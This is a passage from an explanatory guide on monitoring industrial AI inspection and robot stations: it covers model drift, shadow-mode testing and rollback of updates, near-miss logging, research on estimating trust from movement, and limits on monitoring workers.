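The number of flags is the easiest sign to watch because it does not depend on the operator. The invented station averages 68 a shift. If conditions stay the same, chance alone will rarely take that number below 44 or above 92, so a shift outside this range deserves a look. The operators' decisions then help narrow down the cause:

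| Pattern | Possible cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| More flags, and operators reject the extra ones at the same spot | Glare or a new coating | Inspect the lamp and ask purchasing about the part |
| More flags, and operators accept most of them | More real defects, or operators accepting false alarms | Re-examine the scrapped boards |
| Fewer flags, while operators find more defects themselves | A type of defect the model does not recognise | Compare those defects with the training images |
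| More rejections on one shift only | Different light, or different habits in that crew | Test the camera at that hour |

Override records show drift only if operators are still checking. If operators accept every flag, a fading lamp increases scrap but not overrides. If they have stopped searching unflagged boards, nobody will notice that the model is missing a new kind of crack until a customer complains. Seeded boards test whether operators are still looking, so it helps to read those results alongside the override records.

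Operators can use reference boards to tell a fault at the station from a change in the parts. At the start of each shift, the operator puts the same 20 boards of known condition under the camera. If the model's outputs for these boards differ from last week's, the camera or lighting has changed. If the outputs are the same but the number of flagged production boards has doubled, the new boards are probably different.

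### Testing and rolling back a model update

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but a new version can be better on average and worse where it matters. Suppose the person responsible for the model runs both versions on 400 defective boards, including 40 with hairline cracks:

| Defects missed | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hairline cracks | 2 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| All other defects | 18 of 360 | 6 of 360 |
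| Total | 20 of 400 | 16 of 400 |

The new version misses fewer defects overall but five times as many cracks. Operators have learned that the old version rarely misses a crack, so they may not look for one on an unflagged board. A comparison of the two versions should therefore show results for each type of defect, along with false alarms and misplaced marks. The test boards must not include any from the training data.

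The new version next runs in shadow mode, processing live boards while operators see only the old version's output. This reveals slow processing and unexpected numbers of flags. Someone examines each board on which the versions disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree, since both versions may miss the same defect.

Before the switch, the team leader should have a written rule for when to go back to the old version, such as after more than 92 flags in a shift or any missed defect of a type that the old version caught reliably. Going back means restoring the old model, its settings and the on-screen figures for how often flags are right. The team should rehearse this once. The software should record which version checked each board, so that the factory can find and re-examine the boards that a faulty version passed.

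If the model chooses the arm's path or detects people, nobody should switch versions while the arm is running. The old version also needs to be checked again if the tool, load or layout has changed since it was last used.

### Reassessing the worker and the model together

Safety standards tell an integrator how to validate a robot. The employer has far less to go on when deciding whether a particular group of operators still works well with a particular version of a model. NIST's *Super Intelligence (SI) for Manufacturing*, a project page that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology updated in November 2026, reports that a survey of standards found no rigorous models of how people and machines should share roles in manufacturing. ("Super intelligence" here means ordinary industrial AI. An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to use the term in place of "artificial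 intelligence".)

NIST plans to publish a review of existing standards and draft guidance on good practice. Its two test cases for human-machine teamwork are production scheduling and digital twins, computer models that mirror a real process. Neither involves a person beside a robot arm. A separate part of the project is closer to the invented station, since it will study circuit-board inspection by models trained on artificial images. It also covers shadow mode and drift detection.

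The slides for NIST's *Human+AI Teaming Standards Roadmapping Panel*, part of a 2026 workshop, state that "the team you validated isn't the team you have six months later". The panel asked what continuing validation should look like, but the slides give no answer. Until guidance exists, an employer could repeat the check on seeded boards after every model update, after a large change of staff and at least every six months. The six-month interval is a judgement, and a station where a missed defect could injure someone needs a shorter one.

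### Stop and near-miss logs

A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but did not, such as a worker pulling a hand away just as the gripper closes. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a hazard earlier.

Useful details of a hazardous event are easy to lose because the event can happen too quickly for anyone to reconstruct from memory. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoid robots from research papers, industrial demonstration reports and online videos. In about 73% of them, two or more warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The signs included a slipping grip, a blocked camera view, a delayed signal and a person reaching in quickly. Humanoids can fall over, unlike an arm bolted to a bench, and a collection that relies partly on videos cannot show how often accidents happen. But several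 of the signs could occur at any station.

The software should therefore automatically save the ten seconds before every stop, including the arm's position and speed, the sensor signals and the same model details that an injury record should contain. The worker adds what the software can't record: what they were trying to do, whether and where the arm touched them, and how they restarted it. Two minutes should be enough, and this time should not count against the output target.

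A change in the number of stops can have more than one cause. If protective stops rise from five to twelve a shift after someone moves a trolley, people may be walking through the protected area to get around it. A fall to zero may mean that the layout has improved or that someone has disabled a scanner. Reports of near misses can also fall because workers fear blame. Comparing the reports with the automatic log helps, since a month with 200 sudden stops and no reports probably included near misses that nobody reported.

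### Estimating trust from movement

Some researchers hope to measure trust continuously, without questionnaires, and let the robot adapt to it. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had 14 students and research staff hold a beaker while a robot arm poured coarse salt into it. They told the participants that the contents were hazardous chemicals.

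Each participant completed the task 16 times. Between rounds, an algorithm changed how long the arm took to arrive (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the person's body (52 to 65 cm) and how high it poured from. After each comparison, participants chose the movement that made them trust the robot more. A button that was released when they lifted the beaker measured how quickly they reacted, and motion trackers recorded where their heads pointed and how much they moved. The researchers trained several models to predict each choice from the differences in these measurements and in the robot's motion.

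The best model was right 84% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing, but this figure should be treated with caution. The experiment produced only 210 real comparisons, so the researchers generated another 630 artificial ones and labelled each according to the most similar real examples. They do not report keeping the artificial data out of the test, and artificial examples labelled in this way may be easier to predict than a real person's choices. They also do not report testing the model on people whose data it had never seen, although a factory would have to use it with every new employee.

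The same behaviour also meant different things in different people. One participant tended to prefer a movement when paying more attention to the task, and another when paying less. The researchers conclude that such models need to be tailored to each person. They have not yet tested the system with the robot adapting as people work.

A preference for one robot movement over another also differs from reliance. Nobody in the experiment received a wrong recommendation, so the results can't show whether a person who seems trusting would catch one. Even for preferences, an accuracy of 84% would mean about 160 wrong estimates in 1,000 deliveries.

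Letting the robot act on the estimate could increase the risk. If the arm moves faster and closer whenever a worker seems relaxed, a worwho trusts it too much will have the smallest safety margin. The limits on speed, force and distance must therefore stay fixed whatever the estimate. Within those limits, moving more slowly or farther away may make the work more comfortable, but a button marked "slower" would let the worker request slower movement directly.

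### Surveillance and discipline

A personal trust model has to track one worker's head and body all day. The same recordings show who works slowly, who looks away and who seems nervous after an argument with a manager. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It is debatable whether trust counts as an emotion and whether making a robot more comfortable to work with counts as safety, so an employer would need legal advice before buying such a system.

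Counting operators' decisions on seeded boards, whose condition the employer already knows, is less intrusive than putting sensors on their bodies and gives more useful information. But it is still monitoring, and using the results for discipline would soon make them unreliable. Operators who expect a disciplinary warning for each missed defect have reason to tell each other when a seeded board is on the line.

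An employer that never looks at individual results could leave someone at the bench who misses half the defects, putting customers at risk. To address this without punishing anyone, the employer can let the trainer see individual results and give managers only figures for the whole station. If an operator misses, say, ten of 30 seeded defects, the trainer watches that person work, checks their eyesight, lighting and pace, and arranges more practice. The operator moves to other work on the same pay until the results improve.

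The employer should agree these rules with the safety representative before collecting any data. The rules should state who can see individual results, when the employer deletes them, and that the results will not affect pay, ranking or dismissal. Deliberate misconduct, such as disabling a scanner, needs a separate investigation with its own evidence.
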